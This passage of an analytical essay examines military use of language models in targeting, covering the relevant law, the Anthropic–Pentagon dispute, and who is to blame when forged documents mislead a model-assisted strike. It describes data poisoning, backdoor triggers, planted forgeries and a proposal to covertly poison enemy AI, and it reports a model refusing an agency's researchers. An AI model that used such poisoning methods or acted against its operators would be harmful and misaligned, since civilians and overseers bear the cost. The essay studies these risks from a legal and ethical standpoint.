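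The Pentagon is moving away from separation. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe its plan to put commercial models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. They think the plan changes who makes decisions as much as it changes equipment.

### Six jobs, from translation to firing

"Lethal role" covers very different kinds of work. The table orders six of them by how close they are to the weapon.

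| Role | Can people undo an error? | Independent evidence to require | Who can check in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, while the original survives | A human translation of any passage that a strike depends on | A linguist, in minutes |
| Search | Yes, if someone notices that a file is missing | A second search that doesn't use the model | An analyst |
| Summary | Yes, until other reports copy the claim | The cited documents and a record of how they were collected | An analyst, in about five minutes for each important claim |
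| Target nomination | Yes, until the strike | At least two sources with separate origins, neither of them the model | Targeting staff, if there are enough of them |
| Approval | Only before the weapon lands | All of the above, seen by the person who approves | Almost nobody |
| Autonomous engagement | No | Checks completed before launch | Nobody after launch |

Translation is riskier than it looks. Linguists can check a translation against the original, but nobody rereads 6 million pages a day, so they will check only the passages that seem important. If a bad translation makes a patrol report look unimportant, no one will open it again. Search has the same weakness, because an analyst can spot an irrelevant file in the results but not a relevant one that the software left out. A plain keyword search for the site's name and coordinates takes almost no effort and would find many of the missing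 files.

The case for using a model to write summaries is good as long as each claim links to a source passage and someone reads the passages that matter.

Target nomination is the hardest job to judge because the risk depends on how staff use the model's suggestions. A false suggestion wastes their time if they treat it as a tip about where to look, but it may kill people if they treat it as evidence. A model is fit to provide tips if analysts then rebuild the case for each target from the original documents. They probably can't do that for 1,000 targets a day, so the army has to nominate fewer targets or employ more people.

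Nomination and approval are also less distinct than they seem, because a commander who has 14 seconds for each target will mostly accept the software's ranking. An assessor should therefore classify a model by what people actually check after it answers, rather than by the role named in the contract. Formally giving approval to a model would remove the last person who could ask where a claim came from, and no published test comes close to justifying that.

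Autonomous engagement could come soon, though no public document shows a language model doing it. Agent Network, a project in Hegseth's January strategy, will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. On 1 October, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered faster fielding of autonomous fires and target acquisition by fiscal year 2028, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

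A weapon that recognises tanks by their shape doesn't read documents, so planted text can't affect it directly. But if staff use a language model's summary to choose where the weapon searches, a forged report could still send it to the wrong place, and nobody could correct the mistake after launch.

### Three legal tests

No treaty deals specifically with language models, but three existing rules affect whether a military may use one in targeting. These rules apply to different people.

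Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The article binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol, including most NATO members. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel has done neither, so the article bound none of the three in the Iran war. The Pentagon has had its own policy of reviewing whether new weapons are legal since the 1970s.

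Lawyers disagree about whether a program that only informs decisions is a "means or method of warfare". The argument for reviewing it is stronger when the program ranks targets, because it then changes how an army selects what to attack. If an army decides that the program isn't a weapon, it may barely review it. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a September memo by Hegseth, lawyers should complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The memo doesn't apply to Maven, but an army could easily put a language model that reads reports in the same category as a sensor.

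Articles 50 and 52 of the same protocol establish the presumption of civilian status. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. If there is doubt about whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is being used to support the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. This presumption would probably cover a grain store too.

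Many states think this presumption is customary law and binds even states that haven't joined the protocol. The Pentagon used to reject that view in its Law of War Manual. It revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders are now to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual is guidance for US forces, and a later secretary of defense can revise it again.

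This rule applies to the decision to attack, whether or not the software counts as a weapon, but it protects people only if the doubt reaches the commander. The patrol saw "crates, possibly machinery" at dusk, and a commander who read those words would have to presume that the warehouse was civilian. If successive summaries turn them into "missile storage site", he will see no reason for doubt. Circular reporting has the same effect. Three copies of one claim can make a 17% chance look like 77%, and although the law sets no percentage, most people would say that 17% leaves room for doubt. An enemy who wants an innocent building bombed would use a forgery to remove doubt that the law would otherwise require the commander to respect.

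The third rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and realistic testing before fielding. Senior officials must also review most weapons that would select their own targets, before development and again before fielding. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it does.

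Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, which can change it. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with his strategy, and created a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements that aren't in statute. The directive isn't a statute, so the board could waive it, though nothing public indicates that it has. The directive covers weapons, so it probably doesn't apply to a model that summarises reports for a human planner. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", means.

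### Where each party draws the line

Hegseth's January strategy leaves the choice of role to the military. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days and told the department to use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. He also made availability to troops within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for buying a model. An operator who traced 100 real targets a day back to their documents would need all 30 days to show that the error rate was below 0.1%. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The measures of success he ordered include deployment speed, usage and effect on missions. The public text has no measure of false claims and doesn't mention data poisoning.

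Anthropic objected to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, allowed that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical, and said the Pentagon had not taken up his offer to work on making them more reliable. He also listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, without objecting to either. Anthropic ruled out only the last row of the table, and its usage terms also reserved targeting decisions for humans. Passing a false claim to a human commander in a summary would not have broken its rules.

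The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons or in mass domestic surveillance but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Seven months later, the Army had orders to speed up autonomous fires. Parnell may have meant something narrower by "autonomous weapons" than the Army means by "autonomous fires", which is the difficulty Tan describes.

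OpenAI reached a deal the day after Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits all lawful purposes and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human decision for every attack, so that wording alone may not rule out much.

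OpenAI says it has safeguards beyond the contract. It runs the model in its own cloud rather than on devices in the field, keeps its own filters on and has security-cleared staff involved. It also says today's policies on autonomous weapons will continue to apply under the contract even if the Pentagon later changes them. These measures should make it harder for the customer to misuse the model, but they don't prevent an enemy from feeding it false information, because a filter for forbidden uses wouldn't block an honest analyst's request to summarise a forged report. In March, the Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but that wouldn't necessarily cover intelligence staff at a combat command.

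Khlaaf and colleagues object at a much earlier stage than either company. They criticise software that writes targeting reports from open-source material, whether or not a person approves the strike. They also quote Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and that she didn't recommend them for operational use.

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the courts considered a different kind of unfitness. Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation on 27 August 2026 as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25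 September.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Amodei had written in February that Anthropic had never raised objections to particular military operations, which is hard to reconcile with that evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. According to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

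The court decided whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, not whether Claude was accurate enough for targeting, but its reasoning resembles the traceability argument. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description applies equally to the commercial models that replaced Claude, since the Pentagon didn't choose their training data either.

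## Judging the adversary who plants the false data

A forger might write a false inspection report and leave it where the enemy will collect it, leading an enemy commander to bomb a grain warehouse. Armies have long deceived each other in this way. If the strike kills four workers, the forger's share of the blame depends on what he wanted and expected to happen, and on whether the commander's own decision to bomb relieves the forger of responsibility.

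### Hiding, disabling and redirecting

Suppose the enemy keeps missiles in a warehouse and hides them by planting shipping records that list flour. The analyst's model repeats the records, and the commander doesn't strike the building. The enemy could instead disable the model by flooding the collection with contradictory reports about every warehouse in the region until the model's summaries are too unreliable to use. Or he could redirect the strike by planting a report that a working grain warehouse holds missiles, because he wants the bombs to kill the people inside.

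The most developed legal treatment of such cases is *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) by Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law in The Hague. The title refers to patterned glasses that can make recognition software misclassify the wearer. Most of Kwik's examples involve software that recognises objects, but he sorts them by what the adversary is trying to achieve, so his categories carry over to documents fairly well. One category, which can be called diversion, falls between disabling and redirecting. The adversary wants the enemy to waste bombs and does not care whether they hit a field or a block of flats.

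### Intended, foreseen and foreseeable deaths

Deaths are intended if the adversary wants them or his plan needs them. A useful test is whether the plan would have failed if everyone had survived. Kwik explains that a weaker side might want such deaths because causing a stronger side's system to kill villagers can turn the public against that side or make it withdraw a working system. If an enemy redirects a strike to a warehouse for this reason, his plan fails if the warehouse is empty. He is morally a murderer even though he uses someone else's bomb.

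Deaths are foreseen if he expects them but his plan would work just as well without them. This describes someone who draws bombs onto an occupied warehouse only to keep them away from his missiles. Many philosophers think this is less bad than intending the deaths, a view they call the doctrine of double effect. But the doctrine excuses him only if what he gains outweighs the deaths and, on many versions, only if he has tried to reduce them. If naming an empty warehouse in his forgery would have worked equally well, he has no good defence for choosing an occupied one.

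Deaths are merely foreseeable if the adversary never thought of them but a reasonable person in his position would have. He is then negligent, which is a lesser fault than recklessness. For example, a technician who poisons training data to hide radar trucks may not consider that the software could start to mistake buses for radar trucks. Data poisoning is hard to predict, so he may have had no way of knowing who would be harmed. But if he knew he couldn't control the effects on a system that selects targets and went ahead anyway, he was reckless.

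Kwik cites, as a precedent for diversion, British false intelligence that led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods in the Second World War. In the best-known example, from 1944, double agents told Germany that its flying bombs were overshooting central London, hoping Germany would shorten their range. More bombs would then fall on the southern suburbs and fewer on the crowded centre. The home secretary, Herbert Morrison, objected to choosing which Londoners would die, but the deception went ahead.

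The officials foresaw deaths in south London, but they expected fewer deaths overall because the bombs were going to hit a large city anyway. A forger who protects his missile store can't make that argument, because without his forgery the bomb would have hit a military target and the grain workers would have lived.

Disabling a system can lead to more deaths or fewer, depending on how its owner reacts. The hypothetical staff nominate 1,000 targets a day with a model, five of them wrong, or 100 a day without it, two of them wrong. Suppose planted text raises the model's error rate from 0.5% to 2%, so that the staff nominate 20 innocent sites a day, 15 more than before. If they switch the model off after a week, the sabotage has added 105 wrong targets (15 × 7). From then on it prevents three a day (5 − 2), so after another 35 days it has prevented as many as it added. If nobody notices the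 sabotage, it adds 15 innocent sites a day for as long as the staff use the model. A saboteur who cares about civilians should therefore want the enemy to notice quickly, but one who wants a lasting advantage will make the damage subtle.

### Ruses, perfidy and human shields

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I distinguishes lawful ruses of war from unlawful deception. A ruse misleads an enemy, or induces him to act recklessly, without breaking any other rule of war or exploiting his respect for legal protection. The article's examples, quoted by Price (2020), are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, so planting false text is lawful in principle.

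Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. A soldier commits perfidy if he pretends to surrender and then opens fire. If armies did this often, nobody would accept a surrender. Price notes that lawyers generally regard the Article 37 rule as customary law, though the United States and Israel dispute part of its scope.

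Records that describe a missile store as a flour depot resemble perfidy because they falsely claim civilian status. But the ban on perfidy covers only deception that kills, injures or captures someone, so it does not apply if the missiles simply stay hidden. It probably does apply if the crew lets an enemy patrol approach the supposed depot and then shoots the soldiers. A forged Red Cross letter is legally riskier for the forger, because Article 38 forbids improper use of the emblem even if nobody is hurt.

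Lawyers also disagree about whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that only a human can be deceived in the relevant sense, since a machine just executes its program. He has since made a broader argument with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published on Articles of War, a blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. They imagine unmanned vehicles that broadcast medical codes to get past an automated defence, then launch drones that kill people. They argue that this is already perfidy, because otherwise an army that programmed its weapons to respect medical convoys would only make itself easier to kill. The dispute matters less for a language model that briefs a commander, because a human reads the summary and believes it.

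Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack. Suppose the enemy plants a false report that forty families live in his missile store, and the commander calls off the strike. Kwik's first instinct about a similar case is that it isn't shielding, because the deception puts no civilians in danger, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree. But if the enemy instead posted a false public notice that aid workers were handing out food at the missile store, real people would gather there, and the enemy would be using them as a shield.

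Redirecting a strike onto grain workers is worse than most of these deceptions, but the rules on human shields and perfidy don't fit it well. Human shields work only if the attacker knows that civilians are present and holds back, and here he doesn't know. Perfidy involves falsely claiming protection, whereas the forger makes the warehouse look like a legitimate target. The deception still isn't a lawful ruse, because a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule, and Article 48 requires each side to direct its operations only against military objectives.

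### When planting data counts as an attack

The adversary's other duties depend on whether planting the data is an "attack". Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the opposing side. An attacker must do what he feasibly can to check that his target is military, and must hold back if he expects civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. If planting data isn't an attack, the adversary still has to take constant care to spare civilians, but he doesn't have to weigh the expected harm to them against his military advantage.

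Lawyers who work on cyber operations increasingly look at an act's effects to decide whether it is an attack, so planting a false report could count as one even though it isn't violent. Kwik argues that tampering with an AI system is an attack if the adversary intends or can foresee death or damage.

| Purpose | Civilian deaths | An attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting fire onto civilians | Intended | Yes, and possibly a war crime |
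| Redirecting fire onto the enemy's own troops | Foreseen, if civilians are nearby | Yes |
| Diversion | Foreseen or strongly suspected | Yes, if he can foresee death or damage |
| Disabling | At most a risk he knowingly runs | Depends on how concretely he can foresee the harm |
| Hiding | Unlikely | Probably not, unless serious harm to the enemy's military capacity is enough |

Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law that a group of experts published in 2020. Under the manual, someone who interferes with a weapon takes on an attacker's duties if he intends it to hit a chosen target or to strike indiscriminately. If he merely foresees that it will become indiscriminate, those duties stay with the side using the weapon. Kwik objects that this side often can't detect the tampering before people die, in which case only the adversary knows enough to protect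 them.

How foreseeable the harm is depends heavily on timing. Kwik describes an adversary who poisons a system to make it more aggressive, though the system's owner won't use it until next month, and perhaps not near civilians. He thinks it would be unreasonable to expect the adversary to weigh the harm from such hypothetical uses. Backdoors are the form of tampering most likely to qualify as attacks, because the adversary chooses when to use the trigger. By the same reasoning, a forged report that names one building should qualify more easily than thousands of web pages planted years before a war.

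William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, replied to Kwik in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, August 2026). He sees a strong argument for treating someone as the attacker if he takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it against the enemy. He finds it hard to call it an attack if someone only deflects the missile without choosing a new target, because the violence still comes from the side that fired. Boothby expects the cases in between to be difficult. The grain warehouse is one of these, since the forger chooses the target but never controls the weapon.

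The definition also creates a problem when the victims are the adversary's own civilians. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Articles of War, 2024) describes a fictional army that hands out toy turtles in a town its enemy has occupied. A pattern on the shells makes the occupier's automated guns classify them as rifles, and dozens of villagers die. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack. But a government may trick its enemy into bombing civilians in territory the government controls, and it is doubtful whether this is violence "against the adversary". The government would still violate human rights law and its duty to protect civilians under its control, and those responsible could be guilty of murder. Even so, it would be strange if the law of attack restricted a deliberate killing less because the victims were the killer's own citizens.

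Another gap, which White points out in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), is that these rules apply only once an armed conflict exists, whereas most data poisoning happens earlier. The rules don't cover that earlier poisoning even if it causes deaths during the war. White suggests turning to the Martens Clause, a provision from 1899 that protects people under basic principles of humanity when no treaty covers the case. He admits that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict and that it supplies no detailed rules. Planted documents are less likely to fall into this gap, because a forger who wants to affect next week's targets is usually already at war.

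### The proposal to poison an enemy's AI

American lawyers have also considered poisoning from the attacker's side. *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen, 2023) reviewed cyber operations that could slow China's development of AI. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, went further in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, June 2025), urging the United States to secretly poison its adversaries' military systems. He proposed doing this under Title 50, the part of US law that covers covert action and requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress.

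Conti wants to use poisoning to hide American forces and disable enemy systems. An enemy drone might fail to recognise American vehicles, for example, or enemy commanders might lose faith in their software and go back to slower human analysis. He thinks the surest method would be to recruit an engineer inside the enemy's programme. Otherwise he favours backdoors or small distortions that build up over time. Poisoning is cheap and hard to trace, and the enemy has to spend heavily to find it. The principles of the law of war don't bind such operations in peacetime, but Conti would still follow them by targeting purely military systems and using triggers that occur only in military situations.

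Conti concedes that a misfire could destroy the wrong thing, that the enemy might blame the United States for civilian deaths, and that the practice could erode trust in AI worldwide. He thinks protecting American troops justifies the practice anyway. But he also counts misfires as a benefit. If an enemy keeps using a degraded system, he expects delays and misfires to make it less effective in battle. An enemy that doesn't care whom it hits won't switch off a system that has started selecting the wrong buildings. In the earlier calculation, sabotage adds 15 innocent sites a day in this case. Conti's preference for small distortions that escape detection makes that outcome more likely.

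Critics also object that poisoned data spreads beyond its target. White argues that civilian and military users share and reuse data, so corrupted data can reach humanitarian systems or infrastructure that nobody meant to harm. Emelia Probasco similarly argues, in an article excerpted by Homeland Security Newswire, that a service that means only to fool a targeting system may cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies are often easier to poison because they have narrower datasets and fewer security checks.

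This objection applies more to some poisoning methods than to others. False text on the public web can reach any developer, including the Pentagon's own suppliers, while an engineer who alters a private military dataset mostly affects the systems trained on it. Conti's narrow triggers might also limit the damage, as a trigger did in the small agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, but a planted belief has no trigger to limit its effects.

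There is a reasonable case for using a narrow backdoor in a purely military system to hide American forces. The case for gradually making an enemy's targeting less accurate is much weaker, because it depends on the enemy noticing the errors and caring about them. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, warns that attacks on military AI could also undermine strategic stability and that proposals for governing military AI rarely address this danger.

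### Whether the commander's decision relieves the forger

The adversary can argue that a commander read the summary, could have refused and chose to bomb. Kwik takes this argument seriously in his 2024 post, writing that tampering with a decision-support system isn't the direct cause of the harm, because a human operator decides. He asks whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the bad advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that the operator would follow it.

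Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of intervening agency. In the classic account, *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal chain. If I leave a knife on a table and you use it to kill someone, you caused the death, even though you couldn't have stabbed anyone without my knife.

Two English cases show why it matters whether the person who carries out a harmful act is informed. In 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and the nurse's own small child gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was still guilty of murder. In 2007, the House of Lords considered the case of a man who had prepared a heroin injection for another man. The other man knew what it was, injected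 himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the drug to be administered, because the victim had made a free and informed choice.

In the grain warehouse case, the commander is much more like the nurse. He freely chooses to bomb a missile store, but he doesn't choose to bomb four grain workers, because the forger made sure he didn't know they were the ones inside. The forger can't then point to the commander's decision as an informed one.

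The commander is rarely as innocent as the nurse, though. He knows that enemies plant false reports, and he may have approved the strike in seconds. But two people can each be fully to blame for the same death, so his carelessness may add to his own blame without reducing that of the forger, who was probably counting on it.

The adversary is not responsible for the deaths if the commander learns of the forgery and attacks for a different reason. Suppose an analyst exposes the forgery and the commander bombs the warehouse anyway to deprive the town of food. The commander alone is then responsible for the deaths, because the forgery was not among his reasons for attacking.

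The argument from intervening agency is stronger when the adversary has only made a system unreliable, without giving the commander a reason to strike any particular building. If the staff know the system has started making mistakes and keep using it because it is fast, they make a fairly well-informed choice to accept the risk. The saboteur is still responsible for creating the danger, but the staff bear more of the responsibility for what follows.

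The philosopher Joel Feinberg disputed the idea that a free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation. He argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act, for instance by provoking or tempting him. The law also punishes someone who hires a killer, even though the killer acts freely and knows what he is doing. So even if Hart and Honoré are right about causation, a person can share the blame for what someone else freely does.

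A civilian who is to blame for a death isn't a lawful target for that reason alone. A civilian loses protection while he takes a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that this requires, among other things, a sufficiently close causal link between his act and the harm. A contractor who publishes false articles that a model may absorb a year later would probably not meet this test, but a civilian who plants a forgery as part of a particular military operation might.

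### When the text is public and copied

Judging the forger also requires knowing who he was. A logbook left in an abandoned headquarters has few possible authors, but a claim on the web may have hundreds of publishers. If an enemy officer invents the story about the warehouse, a newspaper may copy it in good faith, and a propaganda network may copy it automatically. The newspaper is like the nurse. The network's operator may have meant to mislead people in general without ever hearing of the warehouse.

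Some people poison training data for reasons unrelated to war. TechRadar describes a protest movement whose members want to fill the web with misleading or corrupted material until commercial AI models become useless. So an investigator who finds false text in a military model's training data can't assume that an enemy planted it.

Copying also undermines the usual test of causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without a person's act. Suppose a model will repeat the false claim only if its training data include at least 10,000 documents that support it. A government plants 8,000, and two unconnected groups of enthusiasts add 2,000 each. Either group can truthfully say that the result would have been the same without its contribution, because 10,000 would have remained. But if neither had joined in, the model would not have repeated the claim. It would be wrong to conclude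 that neither group contributed, although each is much less to blame than the government that started the campaign.

Investigators who identify the author may still be unable to hold a government responsible. Under the general law of state responsibility, they usually have to show that a private author acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Pravda case, nobody has published an order or contract showing this. A third country could also plant a forgery to make two enemies blame each other.

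The side that fired usually holds the best evidence, because it has the model, the archive and the logs, but it also has a motive to blame its own mistake on enemy tampering. Conti expects adversaries to plant false data against the United States, which could do the same to them. An outside investigator would need access to the saved passages before accepting either side's account.

Kwik proposes inferring the adversary's intent from the technical features of the tampering. A backdoor gives so much control over the result that whoever used it almost certainly wanted what happened. Forged documents can contain similar clues. If a forgery gives one building's coordinates, appears only where the enemy's patrols will search and dates from the week of an offensive, it was probably meant to cause a strike on that building. A vague article on 150 websites reveals much less about its author's purpose.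 If the logs don't show that the commander's summary drew on the article, an investigator can blame its author for lying but not for the four deaths.

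## Judging the developers, analysts, commanders and states who relied on the output

A forger who tricks an army into bombing a clinic is to blame for the deaths, but the army may share the blame. Someone built the model that repeated his claim, someone else connected the model to an archive, and others read the summary and approved the strike. The forger deceived all of them, directly or indirectly, but some may have been deceived because they didn't do their jobs.

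In a hypothetical strike, an enemy officer forges an order saying that his brigade's headquarters has moved into a two-storey building beside a market, and leaves it in an abandoned truck. The building is a clinic. Soldiers find the order, a clerk scans it, and a contractor's software adds it to a searchable archive. An analyst asks a commercial language model where the enemy's headquarters are and gets the answer that a captured order confirms a command post beside the market. The analyst nominates the building, a commander approves the strike, and eleven patients and nurses die.

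### Control, knowledge and excuses

A person is normally to blame for a harm only if he had enough control to prevent it or make it less likely. He must also have known what he was doing, or been at fault for not knowing. Even then he may have an adequate excuse, such as a threat to his life.

Nobody who took part in the strike knew that the building was a clinic, so whether they are to blame depends mostly on whether they were at fault for not knowing. Philosophers call ignorance that is a person's own fault "culpable ignorance". In a 1983 article, Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the danger, but he would have known if he had read his medical journal. He made an honest mistake when he treated the baby, but he was at fault for not reading the journal earlier.

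A commander who has 14 seconds for each target can't find out much about a building, so the earlier fault may belong to whoever chose that pace.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks culpable ignorance is rarer than it looks, because blame has to start with someone knowingly doing wrong, and often nobody did. On his view, an analyst who didn't open the captured order is to blame for the result only if he is to blame for not opening it, and he may never have realised that he should. George Sher replies that a person can be to blame for missing what someone with his job and abilities should have noticed. Professional discipline mostly follows Sher's view. A surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient, for example, can't defend himself by saying he forgot. Clear rules make the dispute less important, because an analyst trained to open every cited document can't easily say he didn't know he should.

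### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. Normally, he says, a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator through the manual, which explains how the machine will behave. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in ordinary use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator, however, can fully predict a machine that keeps learning after delivery. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for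 blame.

His argument only partly fits military language models. Their weights stay fixed between training runs, so they don't learn after delivery as his lift does. Nobody can predict every answer, though, because nobody can tell from the weights what a model has absorbed, and the archive changes daily. But the army controls the archive and can open any document in it, including the forged order, which a person could have read in five minutes.

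Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He imagines a pilotless aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, and asks whom to put on trial. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they couldn't predict what it would decide after learning from experience. The commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

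Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But he also describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe, and he leaves open whether the pilot is still responsible if a label is wrong. The commander who bombs the clinic is in a similar position, though he can usually ask to see the file.

### Accepted risks, shared blame and debts without fault

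An officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells may miss, and he is responsible if they do. Sparrow says armed forces prefer to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons the same way. He objects that this becomes unfair as machines choose more of their own targets. His objection is weaker for systems that only support decisions, because a person must still approve each target. A commander who knows that a model repeats claims from some forged documents, and uses it anyway, has accepted a risk on behalf of everyone who lives near his targets.

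But accepting a risk isn't always wrong. An artillery officer who checks the range and has a good reason to fire may do nothing wrong even if a shell hits a house. The commander is therefore responsible for deciding whether the risk is reasonable, but isn't automatically to blame for every death.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. This would give victims' families someone to hold accountable, and an official whose career was at stake might insist on better tests. But agreeing to take responsibility doesn't make the official guilty. If he did everything right and a clinic was bombed anyway, he would be like an insurer who pays for a fire he didn't start.

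Several people can each be fully to blame for the same deaths, so looking for a single culprit is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. Often the only difficulty is missing evidence, which good records could solve. A true responsibility gap exists only if an investigator learns everything that happened and still finds nobody at fault.

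Even then, the state could owe the families money. Employers often have to pay for workplace accidents even when nobody was careless, because they profit from the work and can bear the cost. A similar argument applies to a state that chooses to fight with a fast but imperfect system.

### What the enemy's deception changes

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with machines that go wrong without an enemy's help. In the clinic case, the forger is to blame whatever the army did. But the families will probably never see him in court, and the people who believed him may still have been careless.

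Deception excuses a person only if he took the care that the situation required. A bank clerk who sends a customer's savings to a fraudster who phoned is a victim of the fraud, but he is also negligent if the bank's rules told him to call the customer back. Soldiers know that their enemies lie, so their situation requires them to guard against deception.

An army has a better excuse for being deceived when the deception is more thorough. If the enemy had also put dummy aerials on the clinic's roof, sent false radio messages from it and had a double agent report a general arriving, an army that checked these three apparently separate sources would have found support in all of them. It might then owe an apology for the result, but not for how it reached its decision.

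### Six parties to one strike

The developer of the model didn't choose the archive or know about the clinic. The model repeated the order's claim accurately, but it also wrote that the order "confirms" a command post, which a single captured document can't do. If the developer knew from testing that its model overstated evidence from single sources and didn't tell the army, it shares the blame. It shares much more if it advertised the model as able to verify intelligence. Terms of use that require a human decision are a poor defence if the developer knows the customer gives people 14 seconds to decide.

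Suppose the clerk had labelled the order "captured, not verified", but the software of the contractor who connected the feeds dropped the label because the display had no field for it. The contractor is negligent because he could easily have kept the label. If the army told him to remove the labels to save space, and he objected in writing, most of the blame moves to whoever gave the instruction.

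The analyst was the person best placed to stop the strike. In one version of the case, the archive also holds an aid agency's list of clinics that includes this address, and a search for the street name would have found the list. If he had time to search and didn't, he was negligent. He is much less to blame if he had 200 nominations to finish that shift and his superiors had told him to trust the software, but even then he could have taken a few seconds to write "one captured document, not checked" at the top of the page.

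One analyst may skip a search and contribute to a deadly strike, while a colleague skips the same search all week without anyone dying. Philosophers disagree about whether luck can make one of two equally careless people more blameworthy. Preventing the next strike doesn't depend on settling that question, because an army that punishes only the unlucky analyst leaves the careless habit in place.

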